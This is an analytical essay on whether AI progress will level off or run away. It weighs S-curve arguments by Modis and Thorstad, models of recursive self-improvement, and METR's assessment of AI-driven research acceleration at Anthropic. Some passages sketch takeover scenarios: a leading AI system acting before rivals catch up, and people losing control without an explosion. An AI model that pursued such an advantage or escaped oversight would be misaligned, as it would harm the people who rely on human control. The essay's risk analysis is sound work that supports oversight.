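Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, and each catch leaves fish that are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

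This is the best support for the premise, because each discovery directly leaves fewer easy ones. The drug figures probably overstate the effect, since stricter testing has also made each approval more expensive. One objection is that machines might be much better researchers than people. Thorstad grants that they could cope better with a large body of knowledge, but replies that the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it. It seems right that discoveries get harder, but better researchers can still make the remaining ones much faster.

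Modis's examples of society regulating itself are less convincing. In the United States, deaths from car accidents rose until the mid-1920s, then fluctuated around 24 per 100,000 people a year for about sixty years. He suggests that each peak caused an outcry over safety and each low point allowed people to relax. This is a plausible balancing loop, but the number of cars kept growing throughout, so the example shows a limit on a harm that cars cause, not on the growth of the technology.

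The United States had roughly 200 million people in the late 1960s, so a rate of 24 car deaths per 100,000 meant about 48,000 deaths a year. The rate fell after 1980, which Modis attributes to people travelling by plane instead. Safer cars and wider use of seat belts seem a more likely explanation, and if so, the old level was not natural.

Nuclear energy is a better example because the technology itself slowed down. At first, its share of the world's energy rose much more steeply than the shares of coal, oil and gas had. Environmentalists then opposed it fiercely, and growth slowed. Modis thinks they may have been reacting to the speed of growth rather than to nuclear energy itself, but he has no measurements of the opposition to compare with the growth rate. He also drew the "natural" path to which nuclear energy returned by analogy with earlier fuels, not by fitting it to data. Costs and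 accidents could explain the same slowdown. He does suggest that the rapid growth may have caused some of the accidents, which would be a real balancing loop if the accidents then slowed growth.

Modis treats the people in these loops as having almost no agency of their own. He writes that if Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, someone else would have. This raises the boundary problem again, because any successful campaign then counts as society regulating itself.

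Ito's essay contains a strong objection to the claim that technological growth regulates itself, although people could easily cite its S-curves and self-regulating ecosystem in support. He compares large companies to cancers, which, unlike healthy cells, don't limit their growth in response to their surroundings. In Silicon Valley, he writes, shared beliefs and financial success reinforce each other with "very little capacity for regulating through negative feedback". He thinks civilisation lacks the resilience of ecosystems, and he criticises believers in a happy singularity for trusting that a powerful enough system will somehow learn to regulate itself. He wrote the essay to urge people to create the missing negative feedback by changing what society values.

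### Whether the brake acts in time

As earlier examples showed, a long enough delay turns smooth S-shaped growth into overshoot. Even Ito, in his remark about pandemics, accepts that one could cause an extinction before it runs its course, although growth would still slow.

One of Modis's successful forecasts illustrates the difference. He fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species. The curve levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the late 1990s, and the figures for the first few years after 1988 followed it closely. Modis deserves credit for a forecast that could have failed. But about one death in every 43 was from AIDS before the increase stopped, so people were not wrong to want urgent action, even though the alarmists were wrong about the ceiling.

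The time available to regulate AI depends on how fast it grows. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A regulator who began an inquiry at the first doubling would have less than eleven months left, and nearly all the growth would come at the end. Thorstad thinks such growth is very unlikely, with good reason. But the argument for self-regulation can't rule it out by saying that growth would eventually reach a limit, because the regulator would still act too late.

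Chalmers considers deliberate restraint the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide not to build such machines, or stop others from doing so, and the machines might choose not to build successors. He isn't confident that this would work. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent more-than-human AI, because another country might then build it first. One conversation is weak evidence about what a government would do, but the concern about rivals shows why fear of AI might not slow its development. As AI becomes more powerful, people have more reason to fear both the technology itself and a rival getting it first.

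Modis instead replies that when one S-curve takes over from another, growth is slow for about as long as it was fast, and society uses that time to adjust. In 2005 he applied this to the internet and concluded that fast growth was over. He thought use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of people, and was unlikely to go much above 67 per cent in the European Union. He expected about a decade of slow growth. Over that decade the number of internet users worldwide roughly tripled, and use in both places has long since passed his ceilings. A pause may sometimes come, but society can't rely on one for time to prepare.

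### The knee of the curve

Modis's most reassuring claim, made in the synopsis, is that any trend that now looks exponential and is approaching its "knee", the point where it begins to look explosive, can grow only by another factor of seven to ten. If he were right, there would be little reason to worry about where the limit is.

An exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same percentage every year, and where it seems to shoot up depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose the installed base grows exponentially from 1 unit at a rate of 0.5 a year. The curve passes a tenth of the graph's height after 4.6 years if the graph goes up to 100 units, and after 13.8 years if it goes up to 10,000. Modis acknowledges this and therefore redefines the knee as the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious effect on society, a definition he admits is subjective.

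He then assumes that the process is logistic and looks for limits on where the knee could be. To find the upper limit, he compares the S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start. In the installed-base example, the exponential exceeds the logistic curve by a fraction equal to the ratio of filled sites to empty ones. When 13 per cent of the sites are full, this is 13/87, or 15 per cent. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap that large, so a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13 per cent of its ceiling. From 13 per cent, it can grow 7.7-fold, which he rounds to 7.

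This calculation is correct, but it gives only the smallest amount of growth that could remain. The table shows why it can't reassure anyone:

| Ceiling (units) | Base after 4 years | Growth still to come | Year when 13% of sites are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.95 | 14-fold | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.34 | 136-fold | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.39 | 135,000-fold | 23.8 |

In year four, the three bases are almost the same size and all look exponential. A base at 13 per cent of its ceiling can still grow about 7.7-fold, whatever the ceiling is, because 100 divided by 13 is about 7.7. Claiming that this much growth remains today requires knowing that the base is at 13 per cent of its ceiling today.

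The maximum of ten comes from Modis's separate assumption that anything below 10 per cent of its final size can't yet have a serious effect. He argues this by comparison with a tree seedling, which a rabbit could eat. But whether a rabbit can eat a seedling depends on its current height, not its final height. A tree that will reach 80 metres is already 8 metres tall at a tenth of its final size. Similarly, a technology could transform society at 1 per cent of its ceiling if the ceiling is high enough.

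His own cases also fall below the minimum. He puts the knee for American oil in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses, at about 7 per cent of the ceiling, and the knee for world population around 1850 at 8 per cent. He then raises the maximum to fourteenfold to include them. For transistors he gets 12.5 per cent by assuming that at most three doublings were left, which sets the ceiling in advance at eight times the current level.

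The longer population record shows how much the predicted ceiling depends on the choice of data. A curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 is already flattening. When Modis fits one to the years since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, about 290 times the population in 2000. (He also says that the population had completed 23 per cent of this curve, which is inconsistent with that figure because it implies a ceiling of about 26 billion.) He warns that the uncertainty is very large, and suggests that further S-curves could follow the one for the twentieth century. That is sensible, but the same reasoning should apply to computers, in which case the factor of ten no longer holds.

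### Where the limit is, and whether it stays there

The transistor forecast can now be checked. Thorstad gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022. Doubling every two years from 1972 gives about 3.7 billion in 2012, so the eightfold increase Modis forecast would have led to a ceiling of around 29 billion. The 2022 figure matches Apple's M1 Ultra, which joins two chips, but even one of those chips has nearly twice as many transistors as the ceiling. Modis was following Intel's processors, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is close enough to show that the ceiling was too low.

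Oil production also rose again. Modis's curve was well past its midpoint, so yearly production should have kept falling. Since then, companies have learned to extract oil from shale, and American production has passed its 1970 peak.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that he had already made the same point about S-curves. His forecast concerns how much computing a dollar buys across all his stacked curves, so he says that car accidents and AIDS are irrelevant to it. He concludes from the physics of computation that improvements of a trillionfold or more are still possible. This refutes the claim that S-curves alone rule out a singularity, but it doesn't show that anyone will achieve those improvements, because a physical limit doesn't determine how much it would cost to reach it.

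Modis's answer is a larger S-curve around the smaller ones. He estimates how far it has progressed from the life cycles of successive products, which lengthen until the larger curve's midpoint and then shorten. By this method, a worker who loads computers onto lorries and notices that the model names change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology is 87 per cent exhausted.

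He tried this on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor arrived, so he placed it at the midpoint and expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 later went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP, so the midpoint moved. Oddly, he treats shorter product cycles as a sign of exhaustion, but shorter gaps between his historical milestones as a sign that growth is still in its first half.

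The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", also replied briefly to the chapter. He asks what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. Anyone defending the premise has to answer these questions. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human intelligence close to the highest level possible. If he is right, the ceiling on intelligence is well above the human level.

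The slowdown Modis predicts in computing power could happen and still make no difference to anyone's safety. Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 operations a second or more. Modis expects the actual figure to fall short by at least 25 orders of magnitude, mostly because people will stop wanting faster machines, just as drivers no longer demand faster cars. But 10^25 operations a second would still be millions of times faster than today's best supercomputers.

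Thorstad has two arguments for a lower limit. One is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work in improving AI became instantaneous and the rest stayed as slow as before, progress would be only ten times faster. This limit is real, at least until someone finds a way around the slow part. But Ord uses a tenfold speed-up as his example of how people could lose control without any explosion.

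He also argues that performance improves much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvements. He points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

The result depends partly on the units. Strength at chess and Go is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent when they play each other. Each further 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the ratio. Chalmers had already noted that almost any measure that shows an explosion can be rescaled so that it doesn't. Thorstad invites his critics to propose a better measure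 and explain why growth on it would give machines extraordinary powers. This is the right test for both sides, because the machines' abilities are what matter.

### Would a shared ceiling keep AI systems equal?

The AI safety version also has to show that a ceiling on growth leads to a balance of power. If all systems approach the same limit, the leader's advantage should shrink until the others can restrain it. A logistic curve shows what this reasoning leaves out. Suppose two AI systems improve along the same curve as the installed base, from 1 unit towards a ceiling of 100, and the second starts four years after the first.

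| Years since the first system started | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 11.2 | 73 | 27 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 96.8 |

The two systems end up almost equal, but after 11.2 years the first is 46 units ahead, and it may act before the second catches up. A shared ceiling restrains the leader only if the leader can't use its advantage to stop the others from catching up. Even equal systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, because they could fight each other or compete so hard that none could take human interests into account without falling behind.

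## Does AI research feed on itself strongly enough to run away?

The two rival AI systems in the last example improved along a fixed curve, so becoming more capable never helped them improve faster. Real AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. If that model does the same work better, researchers find improvements faster, and the model after it arrives sooner or is a bigger advance. This reinforcing loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it can operate while people still direct most of the work.

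Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that the loop would run away once AI systems could handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the results. But even a laboratory with no human staff can still slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

### Multiply along each loop, then add the loops

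*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be for AI research to run away. The stock is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. The flow is the rate at which researchers raise it. Efficiency affects its own flow through two loops. In the direct loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. In the AI loop, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and the AI then helps with the research.

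Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency makes the AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each extra per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The AI loop then adds 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 per cent, to the flow. If the direct loop adds another 0.4 per cent, the total is 0.8 per cent.

If the elasticities stay constant, this total is the exponent p in the earlier equation dx/dt = r·x^p, so the percentage growth rate rises by itself if the total is above 1. Here the total is 0.8, so the rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and the second elasticity rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the AI loop would contribute 0.7 and the total would be 1.1. The percentage growth rate would then rise even though neither loop exceeds 1 on its own.

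"By itself" means with human staff and computing power held constant. In practice both are growing fast, so an observed acceleration doesn't show that the total is above 1.

The elasticities can also change as research advances. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that step 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the step needs a tenth of its original computing power, the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent. Even eliminating the step would only double the original overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that fades in this way a "growth spurt", and think AI's uneven abilities make growth spurts likely.

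An acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Much of that research consists of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Progress on such tasks could speed up while progress on messier work does not, although a breakthrough in one might help with the other.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

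To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, which includes staff and the computing power for experiments. Both have roughly tripled every year. On these figures, efficiency keeps growing at a steady percentage only if research effort doubles each time efficiency does. For growth to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must therefore improve AI enough to double research effort without any new staff or chips.

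They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests. Across past models, doubling the computing power used for training added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. To meet the condition, each point must then raise research effort by ln(2)/4.5, or 0.154, which they call 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

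The actual figure is much less certain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or 9 per cent a point. By this estimate, AI supplies about 56 per cent of the extra research effort that self-sustaining growth needs.

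Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computing power, so quadrupling each engineer's work less than quadruples the research effort. Both points suggest the true average is below 9 per cent. But an average over 16 months or more can hide a recent rise, and they think the figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17 per cent, above the threshold.

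The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range widely:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as estimated in one 2026 source, the 9 per cent is already enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding help rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation is useful for showing what companies should measure, but the data don't yet support a confident answer.

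The calculation also treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable, an assumption that could matter even more. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large training runs. In an extreme version in the paper's appendix, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computing power. With computing power fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further gains in efficiency don't raise capability until the company gets more computing power.

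### A weak loop does not set a ceiling

Without a limit like that, a total below 1 makes the percentage growth rate fall, but efficiency never levels off. Suppose companies stop adding staff and computing power when efficiency is tripling every year, and AI keeps supplying 56 per cent of the extra effort needed. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones directly, p is 0.56. Efficiency is then about 2.5 times its starting level after one year, 16 times after five and 56 times after ten. By then it is growing at about 21 per cent a year.

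In practice, companies keep adding staff and computing power. Progress from these outside sources improves AI, which produces further progress equal to 56 per cent of the original amount, then 56 per cent of that, and so on. The series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to about 2.3, so a loop too weak to accelerate growth by itself can eventually more than double the pace of progress. At 50 per cent the pace doubles, and at 90 per cent it rises tenfold. The series has no finite sum once the figure reaches 100 per cent.

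Even if the feedback loop is below the threshold for runaway growth, it doesn't follow that progress is about to slow, though someone who expects technology to regulate itself might draw that conclusion.

### Why self-amplification can be temporary

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance with a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

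reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives)/increase in difficulty

Suppose a small advance could make AI research 3 per cent more productive, but half of that gain is lost because some of the AI's suggestions fail in testing or never reach the next model. If the advance also makes further progress 1 per cent harder, the reproduction number is the remaining 1.5 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 1.5. A small gain then leads to larger ones, whereas its effects would fade if the number were below 1. If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number equals the share of needed research effort that AI supplies, so Cunningham and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about 0.56.

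In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change this number, because the easy ideas get used up faster in the same proportion. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary growth.

The number can also fall below 1 again. Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In his main scenarios, the difficulty term is 2/(1 − capability), so it rises from 2 today to 4 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.9. He also assumes that a growing share of AI's contributions survives as AI improves.

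| Potential gain | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a potential gain of 3, the reproduction number is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI. After that, growth stops amplifying itself, but AGI still comes 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. Even the weakest loop, whose reproduction number never gets near 1, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

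Burtsev chose the first row so that AGI would arrive in 2050, as in recent surveys of experts, and he had no data to estimate the gains from, so these dates aren't forecasts. He also assumed the slowdown. Every run ends with a reproduction number below 1 because he fixed the limit of the current approach in advance and made progress increasingly hard near it. He acknowledges that a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

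His extension to several laboratories matters because most of the evidence below comes from one company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company could measure its own loop accurately and still miss this combined effect.

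### The time it takes to go round the loop

However strong the loop is, a gain can't lead to further gains until it becomes part of a working successor. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast a small extra gain can grow:

maximum amplification rate = ln(reproduction number)/delay

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the amplification rate is at most ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. Each cycle multiplies the gain by at most 1.5, and two cycles fit into a year, so the gain can grow at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold in a year, which is about e^0.81. Without the delay, faster research would raise the amplification rate without limit. In the table, the speed of research is the rate at which a small lead would fade without feedback, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

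| Speed of research | Amplification with no delay | Amplification with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 0.5 a year | 0.29 a year |
| 10 a year | 5 a year | 0.68 a year |
| 100 a year | 50 a year | 0.80 a year |

To exceed 0.81 a year, a company must strengthen the loop or shorten the cycle. A three-month cycle doubles the maximum to 1.62 a year. The limit applies to the growth of an extra gain, so AI as a whole may be improving faster or slower than that.

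Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once, and he shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite improvements can't add up to infinity. For a singularity, the generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them have a finite sum, as the doubling times did in the earlier case of p = 1.5.

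He considers a runaway very unlikely. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so repeated rewriting would soon stop helping. Training a better model takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

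Suppose that each generation of AI doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the generations could keep getting shorter forever, capability would become infinite after ten years. If a generation can't take less than a month, the acceleration stops after about 9.2 years and 24 doublings. From then on growth is exponential, but capability doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

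So the end of the acceleration would help little, at least until progress met some other limit. Expecting it to end also assumes a fixed doubling with each generation. If each generation improved on the last by a larger factor than before, growth would keep accelerating even if the time between generations stayed fixed, though it would never become infinite in finite time. Ord finds improvement by a fixed factor plausible, but no law requires it. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would give a useful early warning because those times would shorten before most of the growth happened.

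### Why early reports were hard to interpret

Until recently, the evidence came mostly from what companies said about themselves. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

Code is easier to count than research output, but an increase in code is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding about eight times as much code a day to its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. METR's Thomas Kwa asks what this implies for research output, though he says some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In one of the simplest cases, coding takes half of a researcher's time and every result needs a fixed amount of code, so making coding instant can at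 most double both code and results. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers now use more code for each result, or that coding previously took much more than half of their time.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison of AI and human choices about what to do next in a research project. An Anthropic model beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's models from 2025. Choosing the next step is closer to the skill that the loop depends on, but the comparison still doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

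### The evidence from autumn 2026

Several stronger claims followed within ten weeks. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop in AI research was far too weak to sustain itself. METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's findings with Anthropic's earlier estimates. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports what Anthropic has said since.

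| Date in 2026 | Source | What it measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Cunningham and colleagues | Research effort added per ECI point | 9%, with 15% needed |
| September | Naam | Strength of the loop | A fifth to a tenth of what it needs |
| September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | Pace of its progress compared with before | At least 1.5 times |
| 5 November | METR | Pace of Anthropic's progress compared with before | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
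| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whether this model doubles the pace | No, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a stock-market filing | Whether the company has met its threshold for a doubled pace, given the models it expects | Yes |

#### Naam's case for a weak loop

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for a leading model on METR's standard coding tasks. Naam also points out that, in Anthropic's own figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

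This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because an assistant that needs frequent help can still make researchers much faster.

Naam's estimate is also far lower than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the loop at more than half of the strength it needs to run away. If the loop had to be five to ten times stronger, as Naam estimates, then on their scale AI would have raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025, instead of 4. Such a low factor isn't absurd, since they consider 4 too high. But a loop that weak would eventually speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, much less than METR found. Naam warns that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

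#### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that in August Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

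METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

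The unreleased models made a large difference. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump and no change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Including those models strengthens the case for acceleration, but outsiders can't easily reproduce the result.

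Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons for doubt that METR itself gave. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look like an acceleration. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the estimate may soon be too low.

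The redactions are a more serious problem. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but readers still have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

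#### Twice as fast is not the same as running away

If AI caused 80 per cent of a twofold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. By the earlier series, a loop that supplies 44 per cent of the needed research effort would eventually produce that speed-up. The same calculation for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 19 to 62 per cent. All these figures are below the threshold, and 44 per cent is fairly close to the 56 per cent that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because both calculations rely on data from Anthropic.

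However, the series applies only if growth has had time to settle at its new rate. If the loop strengthened only recently, progress may still be catching up, and the present share would then be higher. It could even exceed 100 per cent, since Burtsev's newly self-amplifying loop also looks like ordinary acceleration at first.

The staff surveys are slight evidence in that direction. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really had doubled, the loop would have passed the threshold unless the newer model scored at least 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them in informal polls, and a faster employee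 doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She adds that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Nobody has established that it does. Crossing the threshold means that progress is twice as fast as before, which doesn't guarantee that it would keep getting faster even if staff and computing power stopped growing, as a runaway requires.

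As Zinner points out, Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because the first covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the second looks ahead to the company's future research. According to the filing, the decision is based on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what current models have done. So the latest announcement is partly a forecast and adds little new evidence about how strong the loop is now.

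METR also looked for obstacles that might soon slow Anthropic down. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

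## What slows AI growth

METR saw no major obstacle for Anthropic in the next 12 months, but other researchers think AI is already close to several limits. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) describes AI as a limits-to-growth structure. They use "growth" to mean scaling, in which companies improve their models by increasing model size, training data and computing power.

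### Six reinforcing loops and one balancing loop

The causal-loop diagram has six reinforcing loops. In the main one, larger models perform better, which attracts investment, which pays for even larger models. The others involve publicity, competition between companies, and the building of chips and data centres. The only balancing loop is a technical one, in which each increase in scale makes the next one harder.

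Bhardwaj and colleagues list six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of new training data, weak returns for investors, too little electricity, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance from residents and workers. They thought the industry was then treating only performance, data and electricity as real limits. Capital was not yet scarce, and pollution and social harm did not slow growth because nobody held the companies accountable for them.

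They argue that the industry's fixes postpone the three recognised limits and shift the costs to other people:

| Limit | Industry's fix | Expected side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | More data centres and more efficient chips | Efficiency encourages further scaling, so total use of energy and water rises |
| Data | Text and images made by AI | Errors enter the data that later models learn from |
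| Electricity | New gas, coal, nuclear and renewable supply | Companies come to depend on ever more energy and neglect models that need less |

For example, people in Oregon have faced higher electricity bills because of data centres' demand.

It is easier to show that burdens are shifted than that the fixes fail. On the first fix, efficiency, Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the largest training run of 2030 would be 5,000 times the size of the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that year. Improvements would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would rise about 200-fold. But a factor of three comes from training for three times as long, which lowers the power without saving energy, so total energy use would rise 625-fold. This isn't evidence that efficiency causes more use, because the projection assumed the size of the run. They acknowledge that the strength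 of this effect still needs to be established.

Whether their figures, also from 2024, show diminishing returns depends on the measure. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 per cent, and a $1 trillion model would reach just over 91 per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds less to the pass rate than the last, but removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures.

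The diagram has no equations, so it can't show how strong any loop is, how long it takes to act or where growth would stop. The number of reinforcing loops, six against one balancing loop, doesn't determine whether growth levels off. If the installed base had six reinforcing loops, each adding 0.5 a year to its growth rate, and all six depended on the share of empty sites, the base would reach 50 units after 1.5 years, compared with 9.2 years with one such loop. It would still level off at 100.

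The diagram also can't support their warning of overshoot and collapse, because that outcome depends on how fast growth damages what it relies on, and they give no rate.

### Electricity

The newest figures are from Texas, where requests to join the state's main grid totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts in August (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, and the grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

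Most of those requests will probably never become data centres. In September the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, sorted the larger projects for its first group study:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, conditionally | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 |

Even the top tier would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the record peak. So electricity is a constraint, but the length of the queue exaggerates it. A developer who expects a long wait also has a reason to apply in several places, which makes the queue longer. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities, which should discourage speculative requests.

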